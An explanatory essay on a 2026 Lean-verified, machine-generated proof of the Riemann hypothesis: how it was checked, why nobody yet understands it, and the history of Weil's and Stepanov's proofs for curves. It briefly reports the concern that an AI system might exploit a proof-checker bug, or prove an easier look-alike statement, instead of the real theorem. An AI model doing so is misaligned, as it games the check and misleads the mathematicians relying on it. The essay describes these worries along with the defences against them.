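# Can people come to understand a machine-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis? Delayed explanation in mathematics

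## What it takes to know and to understand a theorem

The Riemann hypothesis is a theorem about where a certain function equals zero, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Bernhard Riemann, a German mathematician, proposed it in 1859, and for 167 years nobody could prove it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer code, which programs have checked in full but nobody has read through.

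Mathematicians therefore know that the theorem holds but cannot yet explain why. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who has long promoted computer-checked proof, as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Other proofs have left experts in a similar position. People later reworked some of them into a form they could teach, but a few remain about as hard to understand as when they appeared. Comparing those proofs with Alpöge's requires some number theory and some care about what it means to know a theorem.

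### The zeta function and the primes

The function in question is the zeta function. Pick a number *s*, raise every whole number to the power *s*, take the reciprocals and add them up:

ζ(*s*) = 1/1^*s* + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

At *s* = 2 the total is π²/6, about 1.645. At *s* = 1 or below there is no total, because the sum grows past any limit. Leonhard Euler found in the eighteenth century that the same value comes out of a product with one factor for each prime:

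ζ(*s*) = 1/(1 − 2^−*s*) × 1/(1 − 3^−*s*) × 1/(1 − 5^−*s*) × …

This is because every whole number above 1 splits into primes in only one way. Expanding the first factor gives the terms for the powers of 2, expanding the second gives those for the powers of 3, and multiplying all the expansions together gives the term for each whole number once. The behaviour of ζ therefore carries information about the primes.

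Riemann let *s* be a complex number, a point on a plane whose horizontal coordinate is called the real part and whose vertical coordinate is called the imaginary part. The sum has a total only where the real part is above 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to the rest of the plane, except the point *s* = 1, where it becomes infinite. Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) shows this extension in pictures. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and every other negative even number. Mathematicians call these the trivial zeros because they follow directly from a formula linking ζ(*s*) to ζ(1 − *s*). All the other zeros lie in the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The first one above the horizontal axis is near 1/2 + 14.13*i*, half a unit to the right of the origin and about fourteen units above it. The Riemann hypothesis is the theorem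 that every non-trivial zero has real part exactly 1/2. The generalized Riemann hypothesis extends this claim to a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, which number theorists use to study primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7.

In Riemann's formula for the number of primes up to *x*, each zero adds a wave. The zero's imaginary part determines how fast the wave oscillates, and its real part determines how tall the wave grows. A zero with real part 0.9 would bring errors on the scale of *x*^0.9, whereas zeros with real part 1/2 bring errors on the scale of √*x*. The errors can't be much smaller than that, because the non-trivial zeros lie symmetrically about the line with real part 1/2, so a zero to the left of it would force another to the right.

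The errors here are those of the logarithmic integral li(*x*), a smooth estimate of the number of primes up to *x*. Near a large number *t*, roughly one number in log *t* is prime (the logarithm is the natural one), and li(*x*) adds up 1/log *t* from 0 to *x*. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the logarithmic integral gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that under the Riemann hypothesis the error is less than (√*x* · log *x*) / (8π) for every *x* from 2,657 on. At one million that bound is 1,000 × 13.8 / 25.1, or about 550.

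Nobody needs the hypothesis to count the primes up to a million, which a laptop can do. *Improving bounds on prime counting functions* (2021) established Schoenfeld's inequality without it for every *x* up to about 1.1 × 10^26, using a computation that had found all zeros up to height three trillion to be on the critical line. The hypothesis helps beyond any such limit. At *x* = 10^30 there are about 1.5 × 10^28 primes, and the inequality keeps the error below 3 × 10^15, so the estimate is accurate to about twelve digits. The general bound that *Analytic Number Theory and Algebraic Asymptotic Analysis* (2024) gives without the hypothesis is far weaker, and number theorists could not rule out in general that the error grew almost as fast as *x*.

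### Ordinary proofs and formal proofs

A proof in a mathematics journal is an argument written by one specialist for others. It skips steps that readers can supply and cites earlier results without repeating them. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe such proofs as often incomplete, dependent on what the community already understands, and fairly often containing small mistakes. The proofs still work because competent readers fill the gaps and correct the mistakes. Certainty about an ordinary proof therefore depends on referees, seminar audiences, and later users who would run into a serious error.

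Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as a mathematical proof that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that it requires software, called a proof assistant. Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, and Alpöge's proof is written in it.

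Lean users share a library, Mathlib, which, according to Hales, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. A new proof can cite any of them, much as a journal article cites a textbook. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, estimates that the library covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of graduate mathematics.

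Trusting a proof checked in Lean mostly means trusting a small program called the kernel. An author writes the proof in fairly convenient commands, some of which search for an argument automatically. Lean turns the result into a long chain of elementary steps, and the kernel accepts or rejects each one. If a faulty command produces an invalid step, the kernel should reject it, so a reader can ignore how the author, human or machine, found the proof.

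Even that modest trust came under strain in 2026. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026), AI models became very good at finding bugs, and a short spike of bugs was found in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people began to worry that an AI system asked for a hard proof might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner has not seen one try this without being told to. The usual precaution is to export the proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that, given the usual axioms of set theory, it cannot accept a proof of a false statement.

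### What a checker cannot settle

When a sound proof checker accepts a file, the statement in the file follows from the axioms. A person still has to judge whether that statement is the theorem people had in mind.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Buzzard's Lean project, gives a two-line example. Suppose someone states Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as the claim that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* whenever *a*, *b*, *c* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. The statement looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0 + 0 = 0.

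The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis had a near miss of the same kind, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The zeta function has no value at *s* = 1, but in Lean a function must have a value everywhere, and by convention 1/0 is 0. Mathlib's zeta function therefore had an accidental value at 1, and nobody knew what it was. Loeffler's first formal version of the hypothesis did not exclude that point. Had the value been zero, the function would have had a zero off the critical line, making the formal statement trivially false. A delicate calculation showed that the value is about −0.98. Loeffler and Stoll warn that an AI system might prove or disprove a much easier statement that only resembles a famous conjecture, and mathematicians might believe the conjecture settled.

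For the Riemann hypothesis, people have little to check themselves. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, Mathlib's statement is that every complex number where ζ equals zero, except the negative even numbers and the point 1, has real part 1/2. An educated reader can compare this with the theorem in a textbook, and specialists have reviewed the underlying definition of ζ. Other statements need much more checking. Xena mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that depends on over 10,000 lines of definitions not yet in Mathlib.

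In a blog post, Buzzard proposes four questions to ask of any Lean proof, especially a machine-generated one: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether the theorem it proves is that statement, and whether the checkers accept the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applied them to Alpöge's proof. Answering these questions doesn't establish whether anybody understands the argument, and the communities closed by looking forward to work that would explain its ideas.

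### Knowing that and knowing why

A simple example shows the difference between knowing a theorem and understanding it. The sum of the first *n* odd numbers is always *n*². For instance, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16.

One proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*² uses induction, and NRICH, a mathematics site for schools, prints a pupil's version. The claim holds for *n* = 1, since 1 = 1². Suppose it holds for some number *k*, so that the first *k* odd numbers add up to *k*². The next odd number is 2*k* + 1, and *k*² + 2*k* + 1 = (*k* + 1)², so the claim also holds for *k* + 1. Repeating this step from 1 reaches every number. The argument is complete, and a few lines of Lean are enough for the kernel to accept it. But the reader has to know the answer *n*² before starting, and the square seems to come out of the algebra by luck.

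The other proof is a picture:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

Three 2s in an L-shape around a single 1 in the corner make a two-by-two square, and five 3s around that make a three-by-three square. As cs4fn, a computing magazine for schools, explains, each L has two more numbers than the one before because each of its arms gains one. Successive odd numbers are therefore exactly what it takes to grow a square by one row and one column at a time.

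Besides being convincing, the picture suggests a related result. If we start with a rectangle of one row and two columns, the L-shapes have four, six and eight entries, and so on, so the first *n* even numbers add up to *n*(*n* + 1). Someone who has only checked the induction has no particular reason to think of this. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) gives a similar contrast between adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, which verifies the total of 5,050, and pairing them off into copies of 101.

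The induction and the picture are more alike than they look, though. The 2*k* + 1 in the induction counts the entries in the L, with *k* along one side, *k* along the other, and one in the corner, so anyone who knows the picture can recognize it in the algebra. Sangwin and Tanswell (2023), in *Developing new picture proofs*, a collection of diagrams for this one theorem, ask what makes two proofs the same or different. The question has practical importance for opaque proofs, because people may come to understand a theorem either by extracting the idea from the original argument or by a re-derivation, a second proof that others can follow and that may or may not keep the first idea.

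A proof can be certified, followed, explained or absorbed. *Certified* means that mathematicians accept it as correct because proof-checking programs have accepted a formal version. *Followed* means that at least one person, or a group dividing the work, has gone through every step. *Explained* means that experts know the main ideas well enough to state why the theorem holds and to rebuild the argument. *Absorbed* means that mathematicians also teach the proof and use it to prove other things. The odd-number theorem is all four. For example, it can be used to find right-angled triangles. Since 9 is odd, it is the L that turns a four-by-four square into a five-by-five one, so 3² + 4² = 5². The same method works for every odd square from 9 up. An opaque proof is one that programs have certified or specialists believe correct but that nobody has explained.

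These do not come in a fixed order. A referee can follow every line of a proof without understanding why it works. Experts can explain theorems that no program has certified, as is the case for most of mathematics. Formal work can also bring understanding. Taylor thinks that people who write a proof by hand to Mathlib's standard gain perhaps the deepest understanding of it that anyone can have, because they must find the best way to state and prove each part.

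The mathematician Terence Tao made much the same distinction three months before Alpöge's release. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) argues that solving a problem only begins a longer process, in which others verify the solution, communicate it, digest it and finally work it into the standard theory, where a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof". He calls that last stage the slowest and the most valuable. He also considers the case in which an important theorem has a proof that passed every check, yet nobody can explain how it works.

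Some philosophers would not call such an object a proof. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof must be intelligible to people and give them insight. Their objection concerns the word more than the facts, since one can accept it and still trust the checkers that the Riemann hypothesis is true. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) is more moderate. It allows that formal proofs may offer a different kind of understanding from the one mathematicians usually seek, and denies only that formal correctness is enough to make a proof valuable as knowledge. That seems right, because in the odd-number theorem the kernel accepts the induction whether or not the reader has noticed the L.

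Length makes it harder both to know a theorem and to understand it. A proof is surveyable if a human reader can read and take in all of it. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko brought this notion to the dispute over the four-colour theorem. Yu (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, expected machines to produce proofs too long for anyone to trace in a lifetime. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, 17 million lines would take a reader about sixteen years, which rules out following the proof in its original form, at least for one person. It may still be possible to explain the proof, because main ideas can be short even when carrying them out takes many lines.

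To judge whether the Riemann proof is likely to go the same way as earlier ones, we need to know four things about each. The first is why others could not follow it, since a careless exposition needs a different remedy from great length. The second is how long it took to be certain the proof was correct, which was about a day for Alpöge's proof and years for some human proofs. The third is how long explanation took, which is harder to date because it ends only when people other than the author can rebuild the argument, and that seldom happens on a particular day. The fourth is what made the explanation possible, whether it was help from the author, a persistent reader, a new theory or an entirely different proof.

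## The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis and how it was checked

Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all of them are wrong (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). A week before the 2026 proof was released, forecasters still expected a real one in 2035, according to a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. So what Alpöge posted on his website on Friday 20 November 2026 was easy to doubt. Its form was also unusual, with a four-page note, an archive of Lean code in fourteen parts, and no paper.

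The archive contains 175,187 modules (single files of Lean code) and about 17 million lines. Mathlib is the only library it relies on directly. The module Main states five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet L-functions.

A Dirichlet L-function is a sum like the one for ζ, but with a repeating pattern of coefficients where ζ has only 1s. The pattern 1, 0, −1, 0 gives

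L(*s*) = 1/1^*s* − 1/3^*s* + 1/5^*s* − 1/7^*s* + …

At *s* = 1 this adds up to π/4. Number theorists use the function to compare the primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 with those that leave remainder 3. There are infinitely many such patterns, and the theorem covers all of them. Alpöge expected the method to also prove a wider statement with more time, which he called the extended Riemann hypothesis, but the five theorems do not go beyond Dirichlet L-functions.

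### Alpöge's account of the work

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the hypothesis. Much of the note describes how he and Claude divided the labour. By his account, he supplied the direction: he wanted to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem, and he steered the work towards a setting where the same tricks might apply to the primes. From then on, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

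His example of this is Claude's suggestion for how many times to repeat a construction in the argument. The argument descends from one that the Soviet mathematician Sergei Stepanov found for a related problem about curves. For a sum over the primes and their powers up to *X*, Claude proposed about √*X* repetitions. Alpöge thought this one line would make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

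The note also has a timeline, which Claude compiled and Mowshowitz summarizes. It begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result that Alpöge connected with Stepanov's method, and ends just under six weeks later, on 16 November, with the generalized hypothesis. Alpöge thanked the people at OpenAI for their choice of problems, and also thanked a long list of colleagues and friends.

The later steps depend on automorphic forms, which are functions with a lot of symmetry, and he said he had little mastery of the harder kinds. For the parts where Claude was the expert, he was roughly paraphrasing a machine-written summary that he warned might make no sense. This is one participant's account, and he works for the company that sells Claude, so his praise of Claude deserves some caution. His admissions of ignorance are easier to believe because they reduce the credit he can claim.

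Alpöge released only the Lean code, without a paper, and promised to write the argument up properly later. He had finished late on a Sunday night and written to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to ask about announcing the result. He called the timing horrible but felt he could not wait any longer, even though he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument. He thought it would be routine to produce a long written version from the code, but that nobody could read it, and he considered it "obviously inappropriate" to post one.

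### How long is the written version?

In a footnote to that explanation, Alpöge added that he had amused himself by producing more than 250,000 pages, which Claude had called a book. He reported that its first theorem began with the statement that a real number different from 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2.

Many people took the number seriously. On 22 November the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) of the "monstrous length" of the AI's explanation, and he gave the figure without any sign of doubting it. A day later Alpöge apologized. *« C'était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports him as saying that the figure had been a joke and that his code was full of junk, but that the computer checks of the proof still stood. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Alpöge's post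 on X. He found big numbers "extremely hilarious" and, since he could not produce anything readable anyway, "went off the Lean to lengthmaxx" ("lengthmaxx" is internet slang for making something as long as possible).

Alpöge may have made the number up as a joke, or he may really have had Claude stretch the code out to a quarter of a million pages because it was funny. The slang and the footnote both suggest the second. Either way, the number doesn't show how much explanation the proof needs.

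Landymore then states that the paper is "only" 60,000 pages long. He doesn't quote Alpöge on this or name another source, so this figure is much less well supported than the first, which Alpöge at least wrote himself. The size of the code is more certain, because anyone can download it and count the lines. At 68 lines to a page, 17 million lines would fill 250,000 pages, which may be a coincidence.

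The code is also much longer than it has to be. In the same post, Alpöge bet that most of it was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines.

### Buzzard's four questions

Mathematicians usually need months to accept a proof of something this significant, as Yates (2026) observes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, but they accepted this one in about a day. Buzzard had published his four questions for Lean proofs on Xena eight days earlier, and mathematicians with access to large computers started on them as soon as the archive appeared.

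Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted results the same day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the times, logs and files. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate check, which *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports as complete on 21 November. That same afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement declaring all four criteria satisfied.

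### Is the formal statement the right one?

For the Riemann hypothesis this was the easiest question, since the statement was the vetted one in Mathlib.

Checking that a formal statement matches the intended theorem is often much harder. On Xena, Buzzard discusses the computer-checked classification of finite simple groups that the company Axiom Math announced in October 2026. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the sporadic groups. He also looked at the 722 papers that OpenAI released that month. Of the 290 or so theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. In one case the paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary of it.

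A finished proof is some evidence that the formal statement is correct. If the checkers are sound, a proved statement is true, so the proof rules out any slip that would make the statement false, like the stray zero in Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard says something similar about the finite simple groups, where the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. A true statement can still be easier to prove than the intended one, but that is unlikely for Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which is short and leaves out no zero that matters.

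Stating the generalized hypothesis correctly takes slightly more care, because some Dirichlet L-functions have additional zeros with real part 0 that the statement must exclude. Rubinstein displays all five theorems as they appear in the code and explains why they match the usual statements of the two hypotheses. The Lean and Mathlib communities vouched only for the Riemann hypothesis, so confidence in the generalized form comes from the checks by Rubinstein, Sutherland and others.

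### Does the code compile?

When Lean compiles a library, it processes every file and has the kernel check each step, and files with mistakes or missing pieces produce errors. In principle anyone can do this, but large libraries need powerful computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims about the proof until he saw it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

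Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules of the Riemann proof without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of release. He also compared his copies of Mathlib and its supporting libraries with the official ones, and all 8,322 Mathlib files and 378 others matched byte for byte. A doctored Mathlib could have defined the zeta function differently, and every later check would then have been about the wrong function.

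Rubinstein compiled the archive again on the University of Waterloo's servers, with the same result. By the afternoon of 21 November, dozens of people had reported compiling it, and all had obtained the same raw proof file.

### Does the code prove that statement?

Main contains a line announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. That line isn't sufficient evidence on its own, because Lean lets authors introduce their own notation and definitions, so earlier code could change what a familiar-looking line means. Reading all 17 million lines to rule this out was impractical.

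The solution was a second, very small file, which Lean users call a challenge. It imports only Mathlib and states the five theorems with the proofs left blank, so no definition written by Alpöge or Claude can affect what it means. A program then checks that the theorems in the challenge and the full proof are identical, including the definitions behind them. Sutherland did this with Breitner's checker, con-leche, which confirmed all five theorems. The challenge came to 51,692 declarations (individual definitions, theorems or axioms), presumably nearly all from Mathlib and Lean itself. The Lean and Mathlib communities used con-leche and a separate tool, Comparator, for the Riemann hypothesis, and the two agreed.

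A theorem can also have exactly the right statement and depend on something its author merely assumed. Lean allows anyone to declare a new axiom, and an unfinished proof can use a placeholder that Lean treats as one. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, however indirectly. For all five theorems the list has three entries, which are the standard ones in Mathlib:

- two statements that imply each other are equal;
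- from any collection that is not empty, one can choose an element;
- when objects are sorted into classes of equivalent ones, equivalent objects give the same class.

Ordinary mathematicians use all of these without comment. Sutherland found fifteen axioms in the whole environment, all in Lean's core, and Rubinstein scanned the source files for anything else that could introduce an unproved assumption.

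### Is the proof valid?

Checking the proof again is useful even though compiling already involves the kernel. A Lean file can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious or badly written one might add a step to the library that the kernel never checked. The kernel itself might also have a fault, which was a concern after the bugs of 2026.

Sutherland dealt with the first problem by sending the compiled modules through the kernel a second time, in a replay that accepted all 175,187. For the second, he took the usual precaution of exporting the proof for other checkers. The export is plain data, about 62 gigabytes of it, and contains no programs to run. These are the main results that Sutherland had by 22:05 UTC on 20 November:

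| Checker | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of the modules | Lean's own kernel, run again | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | An independent kernel written in the language Rust | Accepted the full export in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Breitner's checker, with a formal proof of its own soundness | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean | Another independently written kernel | Accepted all modules, five of them on a second run |
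| Older con-leche and con-ron | The versions that came with a recent Lean release | Declined to give a verdict |

In two of these results, programs failed to check all of the proof but did not find a mistake in it. The program lean4lean stopped on five modules when it hit its default limit on the number of steps, and all five passed when Sutherland raised the limit. The older versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron declined the proof because they did not support one type of definition that it uses. The current con-leche handles the definition, and by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities also listed con-ron among the programs that had checked the export.

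Two slower runs had not finished when Sutherland last updated his page: a check of the export by Lean's own kernels, which use a single processor thread, and a complete run of Comparator. A day later, the communities counted both the official kernel and Comparator's match of the statements among their evidence. Rubinstein ran nanoda on his own build and found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations.

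Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The verdict did not depend on Claude's judgement of its own work, because Claude Code only launched the checking programs, which would give the same answer whoever started them. Sutherland also published the exported proof and digital fingerprints of the files, so that people can confirm they are checking the same thing. On a 64-thread machine with about 50 gigabytes of memory, con-leche takes under four minutes.

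### Why the size doesn't settle whether anyone understands it

The Riemann proof's length, 17 million lines, is not enough to show that nobody understands it, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Buzzard could not compile at home illustrates. That proof has 13 million lines, about three-quarters as many. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote it in 11 days, working largely on its own at the prompting of Tianyi Peng, a researcher at the company. Anthropic counts 29,511 theorems in it and about 10.5 million lines without the automatically generated boilerplate, or some 350 lines per theorem.

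As far as anyone has reported, nobody has read all of that either. But mathematicians have understood the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for decades. Andrew Wiles completed it in 1994 with the help of Richard Taylor, and specialists have since simplified the argument, taught it to graduate students and used its methods to prove many other results. In the terms of the previous section, the theorem was already explained and absorbed before Claude wrote the Lean code. Someone who gets lost in the code can turn to the published papers or ask an expert.

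So the number of lines mostly reflects how much the writer had to spell out and how concisely. Lean checks every step, so any background theory missing from Mathlib has to be formalized first, and a machine has little reason to be brief because it doesn't tire. Buzzard began a community project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024 and planned for it to take years, partly because Mathlib lacked so much of the background.

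In November 2026 the Lean file was the only complete account of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People reading a formal proof of an old theorem can turn to papers, textbooks and experts for an explanation, but no such sources existed for this one. The file was too long to read in practice, though even a short one could have puzzled people if nobody had explained its ideas.

### What mathematicians knew once the checks had passed

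*Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sutherland put the chance of anything being wrong at "approximately zero". The Lean and Mathlib communities had "full confidence". On 22 November, Häggström thought it sensible to assume only "tentatively" that the hypothesis had been proved. By then, several independently written programs had accepted the same file, and experts had vetted the statement in advance, so the more confident judgement seems better. Any error would have to be in the rules that the checkers share, and con-leche's soundness proof makes that unlikely unless set theory is inconsistent.

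Very few people claimed to know more than this. Buzzard, whose tests the proof had just passed, remarked that mathematicians didn't even know why the theorem was true. The checkers had confirmed every step but hadn't shown which of the 175,187 modules contained the new ideas, which repeated known theory and which were junk. In this report's terms, the proof was certified but nobody had followed it, including Alpöge, who had said that he was out of his element for part of the argument. He intended to learn it, give talks about it and write it up properly, and he expected other people to find short versions fairly quickly.

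## The Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields: from Weil to Stepanov

Stepanov's argument, from which Alpöge says the 2026 proof descends, was a second proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves. The theorem limits how many points a curve can have when the coordinates come from a finite set of numbers. The French mathematician André Weil announced it in 1940 and proved it in full by 1948. Mathematicians understand both proofs today, but they give different reasons for the result.

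### Counting points on a curve

A finite field is a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The simplest ones have a prime number *p* of elements, the remainders from 0 to *p* − 1. In the field with five elements, 3 + 4 = 2, because 7 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5. More generally, there is one field with *q* elements for every power *q* of a prime, and the field with 25 elements contains the field with five.

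Take the curve *y*² = *x*³ + *x* + 1 over the field with five elements, where the only squares are 0, 1 and 4:

| *x* | *x*³ + *x* + 1 | Possible *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1, 4 |
| 1 | 3 | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2, 3 |

That makes eight solutions. Geometers add one point "at infinity", which gives nine.

About half of the non-zero numbers in such a field are squares, and each has two square roots, so one would guess about one *y* for each *x*, or *q* + 1 points including the one at infinity. The theorem is that the number of points differs from *q* + 1 by at most 2*g*√*q*, where *g* is the genus, a whole number that measures how complicated the curve is. A line has genus 0. If *f* has no repeated roots, *y*² = *f*(*x*) has genus 1 when *f* is a cubic and genus 2 when *f* has degree 5. In the example, the bound allows 6 ± 4.47 points, so nine is within the limit.

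To see what this has to do with Riemann, one needs the curve's zeta function. Milne (2015), in *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields*, defines it by a product like Euler's, with one factor for each prime of a number system built from the curve. Its zeros are the points *s* where *q*^*s* equals one of 2*g* particular numbers *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on. The same numbers give the point count over the field with *q*^*n* elements:

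*N*ₙ = *q*^*n* + 1 − (*a*₁^*n* + *a*₂^*n* + …)

Each zero contributes an error term to the count of points, much as each zero of Riemann's zeta function contributes an oscillating term to the count of primes. The Riemann hypothesis for the curve is that every zero has real part 1/2, which means that every *a* has absolute value √*q*.

In the example, *a*₁ + *a*₂ = 6 − 9 = −3, and a symmetry of the zeta function makes the product *a*₁*a*₂ equal to 5. The two numbers are therefore (−3 ± *i*√11)/2, whose absolute value is √5, as the Riemann hypothesis requires. The formula also gives 27 points over the field with 25 elements. If the curve had 11 points over the smaller field, the most possible with five values of *x*, the numbers would be −1.38 and −3.62, and the zeros would have real parts of about 0.2 and 0.8.

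### Weil's announcement

Emil Artin conjectured the bound in 1924 for curves of the form *y*² = *f*(*x*), and Helmut Hasse proved it for genus 1 in the 1930s. Higher genus was harder, and Oort and Schappacher (2016) describe conflicting views during that decade about the right method.

Weil found his approach in a prison in Rouen while awaiting trial for failing to report for military service. *La guerre des recensions* (Audin, 2012) reconstructs what happened from letters and reviews. On 8 April 1940 Weil told his friend Henri Cartan that he had sent off a note without waiting to prove its fundamental lemma, the auxiliary result that the rest depended on. He thought he could see clearly enough to take the risk. He had also assumed another result without saying so, believing that Hasse or his colleague Max Deuring had probably proved it. Neither had, and the theorem is difficult. Weil could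 prove it by 1942.

The three-page note stated the lemma only "in general", without giving the conditions under which it held. Weil later agreed that publication would normally have been premature, but asked, in Milne's translation, "in April 1940, who could be sure of a tomorrow?"

Specialists could grasp the idea quickly. In a review of April 1941, Otto Schilling summarized the argument in a paragraph and hoped for a detailed account. He identified the key fact as being that a certain whole number is always positive. Hermann Schmid, a former student of Hasse's, objected in another review that Weil had moved the essential difficulty into the lemma, which he had not yet proved. Hasse complained in a private letter that Weil, when asked directly, had admitted he could not prove the lemma. The letter is hostile and antisemitic, but on this point it agrees with what Weil had written to Cartan.

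In 1940 people could state the main idea but could not be certain that it worked, roughly the opposite of November 2026, when programs had certified a proof whose main ideas hardly anyone could state.

### Eight years of foundations

By the summer of 1941 Weil had reached the United States and found a way around the lemma. His new proof used only the geometry of pairs of points on the curve, which the Italian geometer Francesco Severi had studied decades earlier. Severi and his colleagues worked with the complex numbers, where mathematicians can use calculus to check their geometric intuition. That check isn't available over a finite field, and many mathematicians distrusted the Italian arguments anyway. Weil concluded that he would have to redo the foundations of algebraic geometry.

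The result was *Foundations of Algebraic Geometry*, which Weil finished in 1944 and published in 1946. He explains in its introduction, reprinted in MacTutor's *André Weil*, that he wrote the book because he needed a firm basis for Severi's theory to prove the Riemann hypothesis for curves. The proof followed in a second book in 1948. Audin, citing the mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre, counts eight years and more than 500 pages between the note and its justification.

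The theory needed to write the proof down didn't exist, so better exposition could not have removed this delay. Once the theory existed, others took up the argument quickly. Claude Chevalley lectured on Weil's proof at the Bourbaki seminar in December 1948, according to the list of talks compiled by the French mathematics institute IECL (2021). Jun-ichi Igusa worked out another version of the proof in 1949.

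### How Weil's geometry gives the bound

Milne sketches a modern form of the proof. It starts from the Frobenius map, which raises each coordinate of a point to the power *q*. Every number in the field with *q* elements satisfies *x*^*q* = *x* (with five elements, 2⁵ = 32 = 2), and no number outside it does. The points to be counted are therefore exactly those that the Frobenius map leaves unchanged.

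The pairs (*P*, *Q*) of points on the curve form a surface. On this surface, the pairs (*P*, *P*) form a curve called the diagonal, and the pairs in which *Q* is the Frobenius image of *P* form another, called the graph of Frobenius. These two curves meet once for each point to be counted.

Every curve on the surface has a number called its defect, which is never negative. The diagonal's defect is 2*g* and the graph's is 2*gq*. The defect is also non-negative for every combination of the two curves. By the algebra of quadratic expressions, the number of points where the two curves meet therefore differs from *q* + 1 by at most √(2*g* × 2*gq*) = 2*g*√*q*. In the example, the defects are 2 and 10, so the bound is √20 ≈ 4.47.

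Weil had to prove by hand that defects are never negative. In 1958, Arthur Mattuck and John Tate gave a simple proof from a general theorem about surfaces that had not been available to Weil over finite fields. Alexander Grothendieck then tried to understand the exact scope of their method and found that the inequality follows from a fact about all surfaces. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) presents these simplifications as a model of how mathematical understanding develops, in which general theories turn a special construction into a routine application. According to Milne, geometers used Weil's *Foundations* for about fifteen years, until newer theories replaced it and it was largely forgotten.

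### Stepanov's argument

Stepanov returned to Artin's curves *y*² = *f*(*x*) over fields with a prime number *p* of elements in *On the number of points of a hyperelliptic curve over a finite prime field* (1969). He used polynomials and no geometry of surfaces. Hanson's *Stepanov's Method for Hyperelliptic Curves* gives a version that a student can follow.

The first step is to count values of *x* instead of points. Call *x* good if *f*(*x*) is a non-zero square, so that it gives two points. A non-zero *z* in the field is a square exactly when *z*^((*p*−1)/2) = 1, and otherwise this power is −1. It is enough to show that the number of good *x* differs from *p*/2 by at most a constant times √*p*.

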